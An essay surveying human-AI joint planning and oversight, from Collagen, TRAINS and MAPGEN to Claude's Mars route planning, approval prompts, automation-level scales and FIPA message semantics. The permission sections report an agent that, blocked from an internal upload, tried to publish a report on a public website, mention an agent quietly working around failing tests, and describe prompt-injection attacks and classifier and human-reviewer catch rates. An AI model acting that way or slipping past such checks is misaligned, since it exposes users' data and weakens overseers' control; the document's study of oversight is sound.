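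Language models have made Collagen's menus obsolete and can discuss a trip without a recipe, but builders mostly ignore Collagen's record of unsettled points. A model rereading the transcript can detect that nobody has chosen a date, but it can also miss this, and the harness has no list to check. The harness could still use Collagen's method by keeping a short form for each task, with the steps, who is doing them and which details are missing. It would then block each step until its details were complete.

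### TRAINS and TRIPS

James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues at the University of Rochester built systems that people could talk to about a plan. In TRAINS-95, a person and the program worked out train routes on a map. The researchers gave the program a weak planner so that it would need the person's help. Its successor, TRIPS, took on harder problems, such as evacuating an island before a hurricane.

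Allen's group tested TRAINS-95 with 16 people, who reached the stated goal in 73 of 80 tasks with very little training. They finished faster when they spoke than when they typed. These are good results, given that speech recognition in the mid-1990s made frequent mistakes that the system had to work around. But the experiment didn't test how people planned without the program, so it can't show a benefit from sharing the work.

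### Plans that users can edit

Today's systems write the plan in ordinary sentences. In Claude Code's plan mode, the coding agent can read files but doesn't change them until the developer approves its plan. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, displays a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in a chat window, or accept the plan. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) considered writing plans as Python programs, which would be more flexible, but chose sentences because people find them easier to understand.

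The user can also take over while the agent is working, for instance by clicking a different seat in the browser where it is booking a shuttle. If the lead agent decides the plan needs to change, it drafts a new one for approval.

Cocoa, an editor for researchers' project documents, goes further in dividing the work between user and agent. The agent proposes steps, and the user can take on any step or leave it to the agent. Users can run the steps one at a time, correct a result (by deleting irrelevant papers, say), and then change the remaining steps. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) present this as a form of mixed-initiative interaction and cite Horvitz. They also rediscovered how MAPGEN's users preferred to work, in small pieces that a person can inspect before going on.

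### What the user studies found

Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects in 90-minute sessions, using Cocoa for one task and a chat assistant for another. Participants rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3). They were also more involved when using it, spending 34% of their time just inspecting output, compared with 54% in the chat condition. The two systems didn't differ significantly in ease of use or in the usefulness of their results, which had a median rating of 3.5 for both.

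Cocoa's users edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. In the lab, most of them gave every step to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, often the ones that involved the main research idea. A short test may therefore exaggerate how much people want to delegate.

Mozannar and colleagues report a larger benefit, but with simulated users. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly alone. It answered 42.6% correctly when a stronger language model played the user, and 51.9% when the user was played by the same model but given background information about each question. That information included a human-written plan, and the simulated user also answered for the system whenever it gave no answer, which happened in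 18% of tasks. The experiment shows that an agent can benefit from a better-informed partner. However, simulated users don't get bored as real users might, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of planning together from that of the extra information.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people at an industrial research laboratory eight questions each, with draft plans that could contain errors. Participants had to repair the plans and get the right answers. For half of the questions, they could only edit single steps by hand or have the model rewrite the whole plan. For the other half, they could also have it rewrite a selected part, or merge and split steps. The researchers expected the additional tools to lead to better plans, but participants made slightly better plans with the basic tools. The additional tools did save some effort and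 back-and-forth.

The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they began to accept results that merely looked plausible. Their trust in the model's editing help had also grown by then. A study of 13 people can't measure this effect reliably, but the pattern is a problem for any design that relies on a person to catch errors in one plan after another.

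A larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), points the same way. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied 248 people who used an LLM agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. Participants easily put too much trust in plans that seemed plausible. Involving them while the agent carried out the plan could considerably improve the agent's performance but, as Feng and colleagues note, it demanded a lot of mental effort. The staff who used MAPGEN were under pressure too, but they had advantages that a user who clicks "accept" on a list of sentences lacks. They were trained for the job, they had to defend the plan in front of colleagues, and the program had already ruled out conflicts between its constraints.

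### Changing one part of a plan

MAPGEN's users wanted changes to stay small, and they would have liked to lock parts of a plan. Locking is easy with an LLM, because the harness can send the model only the part to be changed. He and colleagues tested what this does to the result. They took correct plans, damaged each one in a known way, and had a model repair it from a written instruction. For arithmetic problems they also ran the repaired plans and counted correct answers:

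| Repair needed | Model rewrites whole plan | Model rewrites selected part, sees only that part | Model rewrites selected part, sees whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Reword a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |

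Locking the rest of the plan did little harm when the change was local, but a lot when the change affected how steps connect. Letting the model see the whole plan helped with those repairs, but not enough to make up for the locking. Locking is meant to prevent unwanted changes to other steps, but few steps changed here even without it. When the model rewrote the whole plan, at least 97% of the steps outside the target stayed the same, on average, for every kind of repair. Participants in the user study still considered a full rewrite risky.

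MAPGEN could keep changes small because, when a user moved one time in the plan, EUROPA recalculated all the times that depended on it. A plan written as a list of sentences has no such links. For a short plan, the best available substitute may be to let the model rewrite the whole plan and have the harness show exactly which steps changed, as diff tools do for code. Whether this works for plans with hundreds of steps is unknown.

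### Perseverance, December 2025

On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 meters along routes that a Claude model had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analyzed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed places where the rover starts following new instructions. Human planners normally do this by hand. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model wrote the commands in the rover's markup language, built the path from ten-meter segments, and then criticized and revised its draft.

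Engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

The two accounts differ on what people contributed. NASA's announcement describes the route as planned without input from human route planners and mentions no corrections. According to Anthropic, the engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. They divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor, where pictures taken from the ground gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. Anthropic also says the model hadn't seen those pictures, whereas NASA says the model used the same images and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is probably more accurate on this point, because it is more specific and slightly less flattering to the company's own product.

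The arrangement closely resembles MAPGEN's. A program drafts a plan, trained staff adjust it, and the mission checks the result before sending it. But the rover drivers accepted a complete plan with few changes, which MAPGEN's users seldom did. The task may explain this difference better than the technology does. An expert can see most of what is wrong with a route by looking at it on a map, but a timetable doesn't show why the drive has to wait until noon.

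Two drives demonstrate the method but are too few to count as a trial, and the engineers only estimate that it will halve planning time. The method seems not to have become routine. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026) still described rover planners on Earth as selecting the waypoints. Between waypoints, the rover steers itself with AutoNav, an older navigation system that has evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance driven.

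"First AI-planned drive" should also be read narrowly, since AI had helped to plan the daily activities of Mars rovers since 2004. Some of that planning now happens on the rover itself. Perseverance used to carry out its activities at times that staff had fixed in advance. Since October 2023, software on board has adjusted those times according to current conditions and how long each activity really takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that this has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. No comparable figure exists for the routes that Claude planned.

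### Consistency and the price of a model

A constraint network can show whether any schedule can satisfy a set of time limits, which a plan written in sentences can't do. An LLM can write "photograph the rock, take a reading, then drive" even if the morning is 15 minutes too short. Simulation, as in the Perseverance drives, catches many such errors, but only after the model has produced a complete draft, and a failed draft doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. MAPGEN's users, by contrast, could see how far an activity would move before they moved it.

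This assurance depended on the quality of the model behind it. EUROPA could not account for a hazard that its developers had left out, and a valid plan could still be a poor one. The approach also took a lot of work. Getting MAPGEN ready took several years, during which the developers had to describe the rover's activities and rules in formal terms, and Collagen needed recipes for every application. Few people would have done that much work to get help with a literature review or a shuttle booking.

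That kind of modeling is mostly obsolete for drafting a plan, but not for checking one. JPL's engineers prepared Claude by collecting data and experience from years of driving, which still took expertise but didn't require them to write a planner. They could trust Claude's routes because they already had a detailed model of the rover, the digital twin, to check them with. A person planning a conference with an LLM agent has no digital twin, but most of what can go wrong involves a few dates, durations, room sizes and prices. A harness could have the LLM enter those in a table and use ordinary code to check the totals and overlaps after every edit, which takes an afternoon to build.

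## Approval prompts and scales of autonomy

JPL's engineers could check Claude's routes with a virtual rover, but a developer supervising a coding agent often has only a line of text, such as a command to delete a folder, and a choice between yes and no.

### Four ways to get permission

Harnesses for coding agents handle permission in four main ways:

- per action: the harness shows an approval prompt before each file change or shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system);
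- by allowlist: the user approves certain commands in advance, and the harness asks about the rest;
- by classifier: a separate automatic check allows or blocks each action;
- not at all.

Claude Code offers all four. When Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026, Claude Code prompted the user by default for every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some developers avoided the prompts by switching off permission checks. On August 14, the classifier became the default for new sessions on several plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has comparable settings, called Auto-review and Full Access.

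In auto mode, the harness applies the user's rules first, but it ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier then blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to approval prompts. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

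Agents that operate a browser or a desktop can't reasonably ask the user to approve every click, so they ask at particular points. Dots ask before they buy something, for example, and OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, handed control to the user when a site required a password.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code from a period when it still asked for approval of each action by default. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

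| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. People also interrupt for reasons other than stopping a dangerous action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

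The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were for a choice between approaches and only 11% were to request approval. Nobody checked whether it had asked at the right moments.

The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. A language model made these judgments, and it tended to overestimate how often a person was involved.

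In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. Careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action was safe, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered everything that runs through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

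### A dangerous command among safe ones

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

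| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

As the bottom row shows, the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

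These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers have. Anthropic also sells the product and wants people to leave it running. The biggest omission from the results is the false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

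Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no classifier could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking setup command that steals data. He would rather keep dangerous tools and data out of the agent's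 reach, which doesn't depend on a person or machine recognizing a bad command.

### Approvals that have no effect

A user's answer to a prompt matters only if the harness acts on it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 simulated customer-service cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action, but the models left 7 of 300 approved actions unfinished, in some cases asking again about something the user had already approved.

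The harnesses and workflows around the models caused more trouble. When CrewAI, a framework for building agents, resumed certain paused jobs, it failed to run the approved step in 336 of 672 cases, although it had saved the approval. Of 59 comparable public workflows on the automation platform n8n, four carried out the protected action after the user clicked "Reject". Three of the four never checked which answer the user had given.

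Approvals can also go out of date. In one test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the Agno framework made the transfer anyway, in all four cases with each model. This is the BDI question of when to drop an intention. An approval is valid only while its conditions hold, so the harness should store those conditions with the approval and recheck them just before acting.

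### Scales from manual to automatic

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles that people control from a distance. It has ten levels, which later researchers usually quote in a simplified form:

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | A plain text editor |
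| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | An assistant that suggests code |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | An approval prompt |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The Elves' five-minute limit |
| 7–9 | Acts, then tells the person always, if asked, or if it decides to | An agent with permission checks off |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | An agent nobody can monitor or stop |

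*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) scores automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It does so because one number can't describe a job in which the computer handles some parts and the person handles others. For example, a coding agent might search the whole codebase and diagnose a bug without asking, let the developer choose between two repairs, and need approval to run each command. It would score high on the first two stages, low on the third and in the middle on the last.

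Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, returned to a single scale but defined its levels by the user's role. Their example is one agent with fixed abilities that gets a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

1. Operator: the user does the research and calls on the agent for a summary or some code.
2. Collaborator: both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over any part.
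3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only for things like a password or permission for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

The example supports their main argument, that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't follow from ability. But the levels are hard to assign to real products. A developer in auto mode mostly acts as an approver, but can also interrupt, edit the code or ask for a plan first, as users do at lower levels. The proposed test for assigning a level could also give an agent a low autonomy rating for being incompetent. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and a user then helps more and more until it succeeds. An agent that does poor work would need a lot of help even if it never asked for anything.

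### The case against levels

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Gary Klein, David Woods, Matthew Johnson and their colleagues objected to treating autonomy as a single quantity that designers should increase. Bradshaw separated what a machine can do from what it is allowed to do. A robot may be able to open a door but be forbidden to, or it may be allowed to open the door but lack a hand to open it with. Feng and colleagues rediscovered much of this distinction. They describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs without supervision, and another that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

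Another objection is that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, give the example of a guide dog. The dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner has to direct the dog, a job that didn't exist before. Approval prompts also create new work, since a developer who writes code by hand never has to judge dozens of commands that someone else has proposed.

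The critics wanted designers to ask what makes a machine a good partner. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, gave two requirements. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, expanded the list. A machine that works as a member of a team should:

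1. keep a "Basic Compact", an agreement to work together and to signal if it can't continue;
2. model what the others intend and whether they are having trouble;
3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret other people's signals;
7. negotiate about goals;
8. treat plans as provisional and open to discussion;
9. help direct attention to what matters;
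10. keep down the effort that coordination takes.

The Basic Compact resembles a joint intention, since both require anyone who drops out to tell the rest. Klein and colleagues' most instructive example is an autopilot that can compensate for ice building up on one wing without telling the crew. The pilots may notice only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over too late or unprepared. A coding agent that quietly works around one failing test after another creates the same risk. Klein and colleagues doubted that a simple alarm would solve the pilots' problem, because an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late.

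The article argues from examples and reports no experiment. Language models have made part of it outdated. In 2004, few agents could understand much of what their users signaled, and the article predicted that future ones would interpret language literally, as a small child might. Today's agents understand an irritated "no, the other one" well enough. They have improved less in predictability, since the same request can produce different actions on different days.

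### Coactive design: picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues turned these requirements into a design method. Its central idea is interdependence, meaning the relationships through which partners in a joint activity make up for what each lacks (hard dependencies) or help each other do better (soft dependencies). The designer breaks a task into steps and colors a table to show who could do each step and who could help:

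| Color | Person or machine doing the step | Partner who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The designer then works out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct for the useful combinations to work.

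Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task included picking up a hose:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Can't | Can do it easily | Let the operator place a virtual hose in a 3D model, which told the robot where the real one was |
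| Carry out footsteps | Must do it | Can help little because of the delay | Worked hard on reliable walking |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it and the other help |
| Check the grip | Can't | Can, from a good angle | Added a view that the operator could move around the model |

The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This often failed, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then made the script run one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. But when a movement was wrong, the operator could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

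During five hose tasks, the team ran 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. In an average task, the operator paused scripts nine times to check them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. It also kept a way of moving single joints, which accounted for about 1% of arm commands but saved three of the five tasks.

The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result is encouraging for the method but doesn't isolate its effect, because the teams also differed in their software and operators. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without the method.

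A bare approval prompt resembles the second version of the script, which the team rejected. It shows the next step and lets the user stop it but not improve it. Prompts also often come at the wrong point. Suppose an agent must rename a column in a customer database. It can find every use of the column in the code on its own, but only the developer knows that an outside accounting firm reads the old column every month. An interdependence table would show that the agent needs the developer's help to find everything that uses the column, so the agent should ask about outside users before it writes anything. A prompt to approve the finished renaming script comes too late and doesn't mention the firm. Coactive design has been ignored, but it still applies here because permission settings sort actions by how risky they look and don't account for who knows what.

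### What a single number is good for

Regulators and customers can't study an interdependence table for every product. The usual model for a simpler label is the driving automation scale from SAE, an engineering society. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites that scale as evidence that regulation and industry practice can be based on levels, and uses Feng's five levels to set how strict an organization's controls should be. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report supported by the Australian government, also treat Feng's level of autonomy as a factor in an agent's risks.

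Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. An outside body would issue them after testing, and a developer who added a tool would have to renew them. A single scale is sensible here because a ceiling is one number. But a Claude Code user can change permission modes with a keyboard shortcut, so a certificate would have to cover the most permissive mode or require the company to lock it.

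A label could also reassure people too much. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing one simple approval to do something harmful is about as risky as one needing none. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so the difference between an approver and an observer may be small for many users.

Designers need more detail than buyers do, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) could serve both. It distinguishes four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to divide it up, to start it, and to change how the team works together. It then combines these into five levels, which it relates to Sheridan and Verplank's.

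### Reliable automation and inattentive people

Psychologists measured the effect behind the 97% approval rate decades before coding agents existed. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to catch any fault the system missed. The system's reliability stayed at either 56% or 88% for some participants and switched between those rates every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and 82% when it changed. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants did very well in both conditions.

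People with several tasks and a reliable assistant spend less time checking the assistant. Researchers call this complacency, but it is partly a reasonable way to divide attention. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simple simulator with or without an automatic aid that alerted them to events. Both groups had accurate gauges. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid on the same events.

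People can also lose track of a process they no longer control. Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested this with 30 participants in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the automation worked, participants did best when it carried out actions for them, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

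Researchers disagree about how general this trade-off is. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found support for it in a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defends the underlying model against Kaber's doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with Kaber. They argue that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and they want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations.

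### Supervising several coding agents

A developer who supervises one agent and has nothing else to do is like the participants who only watched the gauges, while one who supervises five agents during a meeting is like those who also had to fly. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The older results suggest that the reviews also get worse as the other work increases, though Anthropic's experiment measured only the number of earlier prompts.

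The effects found in the old experiments therefore probably also occur with coding agents, and the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is direct evidence that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. The percentages from the flight experiments don't apply to coding agents, because those experiments used short sessions and gauges that anyone could read at a glance. Judging a shell command takes expertise and often some knowledge of the project, which should make coding agents harder to supervise than the simulated engines were.

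A pilot may have seconds to respond to a failure, but a developer can test and review most code before anyone uses it, and can undo most of an agent's actions. The developer can therefore safely ignore many individual commands, as long as the harness reliably separates out the few that can't be undone. The loss of awareness is harder to avoid. After an agent has worked alone for three hours, the developer may have to repair a program that nobody on the team has read. Tests can show that the program is broken, but they don't give the developer the understanding that writing it would have.

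Builders have rediscovered that people stop checking a reliable machine, and have responded by giving the routine checks to a classifier. This is a reasonable use of the evidence, but it makes the remaining human job more like the one people did badly in the 1993 study, because the classifier will rarely make a mistake that anyone notices. The contrast between steady and changing reliability suggests a remedy that builders could test, in which the harness occasionally shows users a harmless fake of a dangerous request and tells them immediately if they approve it.

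Accountability may help too. In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that those who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, so a warning on the prompt probably won't work. Asking users less often, and about larger matters, looks more promising. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read proposals when they care about the subject and their answer can change the result.

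## KQML and FIPA: languages for messages between agents

A person can usually work out what a badly worded approval prompt means, but programs in the 1990s could not do that with messages from other programs, especially programs written by another company. Researchers therefore designed agent communication languages, which are message formats that label each message as a kind of act, such as a request, a statement or a promise.

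### From speech acts to KQML

Labeling messages this way comes from speech-act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle set out in the 1960s. They treated speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a soccer match. When the referee says "foul", it is a foul, and the state of the game changes. A player who shouts the same word has no such effect, and a fan who posts it online can only inform or misinform readers. The theory separates what an utterance is about from what the speaker does with it. "The door is shut", "Shut the door" and "I will shut the door" all concern a shut door, but they are a statement, a request and a promise.

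In about 1990, the US Defense Department's research agency launched the Knowledge Sharing Effort. According to Botti, the project concluded that programs need one language for writing down facts, another for defining the terms in those facts, and a third for the exchange itself. For the exchange, it produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. KQML's message types, called performatives, include ask-if, tell, perform and reply (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2018, lecture slides). For example, a simple message has the performative "tell", a sender, a receiver and the content "raining".

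KQML treats each agent as if it were a database. Its message labels, called performatives, include "tell", which reports an entry, and "ask-if", which looks one up. Their meanings were loosely defined, so research groups developed their own dialects, and agents from different projects could not understand each other. Many developers also replaced the other performatives with variants of "tell", which defeated the purpose of having different labels.

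The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit in Geneva, tried to prevent dialects by giving every message type a formal definition. It based its language on one that France Télécom had built for user interfaces. By June 2002, FIPA had 56 member companies and universities. That December, it approved a standard set of 22 message types.

### One FIPA message, field by field

In an example from its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) has agent *i* ask agent *j* to deliver a box:

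| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | request | States the kind of act |
| sender | *i* | Identifies who is asking |
| receiver | *j* | Identifies who should act (there can be several receivers) |
| content | *j* delivers box017 to location 12, 19 | Describes the action |
| language | fipa-sl | Names the formal language of the content |
| protocol | fipa-request | Names the pattern of messages that this one belongs to |
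| reply-with | order567 | Gives a label for the answer to quote |

Agent *j* answers with the performative "agree". Its message repeats the action, gives order567 in the in-reply-to field, and adds that the order has low priority.

The *ACL Message Structure Specification*, also from FIPA (2002), lists 13 fields. Besides those in the example and in-reply-to, a message can specify another agent to receive the answers, the content's encoding and vocabulary, a conversation identifier, and a deadline for a reply. Only the performative is compulsory in every message, but a message that names a protocol must also include a conversation identifier, which FIPA's own box example lacks.

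An agent that can't process a message should reply "not-understood", the only message type that every FIPA agent has to support. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent sends this reply because it doesn't recognize the other agent's vocabulary.

### A Contract Net exchange

FIPA advised developers to have agents follow a protocol that sets out which messages can follow which, instead of working out each reply from the formal definitions alone. It called the second approach "an extremely ambitious undertaking". The best-known protocol is the Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980 and FIPA later adopted. One agent announces a job, others bid for it, and the first agent awards it to the best bidder.

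FIPA's examples include a sale of plums. With three invented sellers, a complete exchange could go like this:

1. A buyer sends a call for proposals to Ash Farm, Birch Farm and Cedar Farm. It wants 50 boxes of plums for less than $10 and sets a deadline for replies.
2. Ash Farm proposes to sell the boxes for $5, and Birch Farm proposes $8. Cedar Farm refuses because it has no plums.
3. At the deadline, the buyer compares the bids. It accepts Ash Farm's proposal and rejects Birch Farm's, giving the price as the reason.
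4. Ash Farm delivers the plums and informs the buyer that it has done so. If something goes wrong, it sends a "failure" message with the reason.

A crashed seller doesn't hold up the sale, because the buyer stops waiting at the deadline. The buyer also doesn't need to know what the sellers have in stock, because each seller decides for itself whether to bid, whereas today's subagents can't decline a job.

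### Meanings that nobody could check

FIPA defined each message type by the beliefs and intentions of the agents. When agent *i* informs agent *j* that a statement φ is true, the definition has two parts:

condition for sending: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

intended effect: Bⱼφ

Here Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes φ or believes its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. The sender must believe the statement and must not think the receiver already has a view on it. The aim is for the receiver to believe it too.

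Many of the other definitions build on this one. "Agree" is formally an "inform" message stating that the sender intends to carry out an action. When agent *j* agrees to deliver the box, it therefore reports an intention without taking on an obligation. If the box never arrives, *j* has still followed the standard as long as it had the intention when it sent the message.

Nobody can tell from an agent's messages whether it has the beliefs and intentions that FIPA's definitions require. An engineer could read the intentions of a PRS agent, but most programs don't store beliefs and intentions separately, and companies don't usually show their code to competitors. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, raised this objection in 1998, arguing that a standard is useless if nobody can tell which agent has broken it. Under definitions like FIPA's, an agent complied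 if its designer said it did. FIPA's specification requires agents to behave according to the formal definitions but acknowledges that testing whether they do was an unsolved problem.

Singh also pointed out that such definitions rule out some ordinary business. At the end of a negotiation, a seller may want to restate the agreed price for the record, but it can't "inform" a buyer who already knows the price. The definitions also assume that agents are sincere, which is unrealistic between competitors. A footnote in FIPA's specification puts insincere agents outside its scope. In human trade, convention matters more than private intention, so the winning bidder at an auction owes the money even if they never meant to pay.

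Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* makes clear that the objection applies mainly to agents with different owners and designs. The objection doesn't affect STEAM's pilots, because Tambe's group wrote all of them.

### Social commitments

Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create. A social commitment is an obligation that one agent owes another and that an outsider can check from their messages and actions. *Empty Commitments*, which builds on his work, gives a commitment six parts: a debtor, a creditor, an action, a condition that makes the action due, a period for doing it, and the terms on which the debtor is released.

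Suppose that Ash Farm also promises to deliver by Friday. Its commitment could then go through these stages:

| Event | Ash Farm's commitment |
|---|---|
| Ash Farm offers 50 boxes for $5 | Created, but depends on the buyer's acceptance |
| The buyer accepts | In force, and the buyer now owes $5 |
| The plums arrive on Thursday | Discharged |
| Friday passes without a delivery | Violated |
| The buyer no longer wants the plums and says so | Released |
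| Ash Farm withdraws | Cancelled, if the rules of the market allow it |

An auditor could work out the stage from the messages and the delivery record, without seeing either agent's code. The stage does not depend on whether Ash Farm ever intended to deliver.

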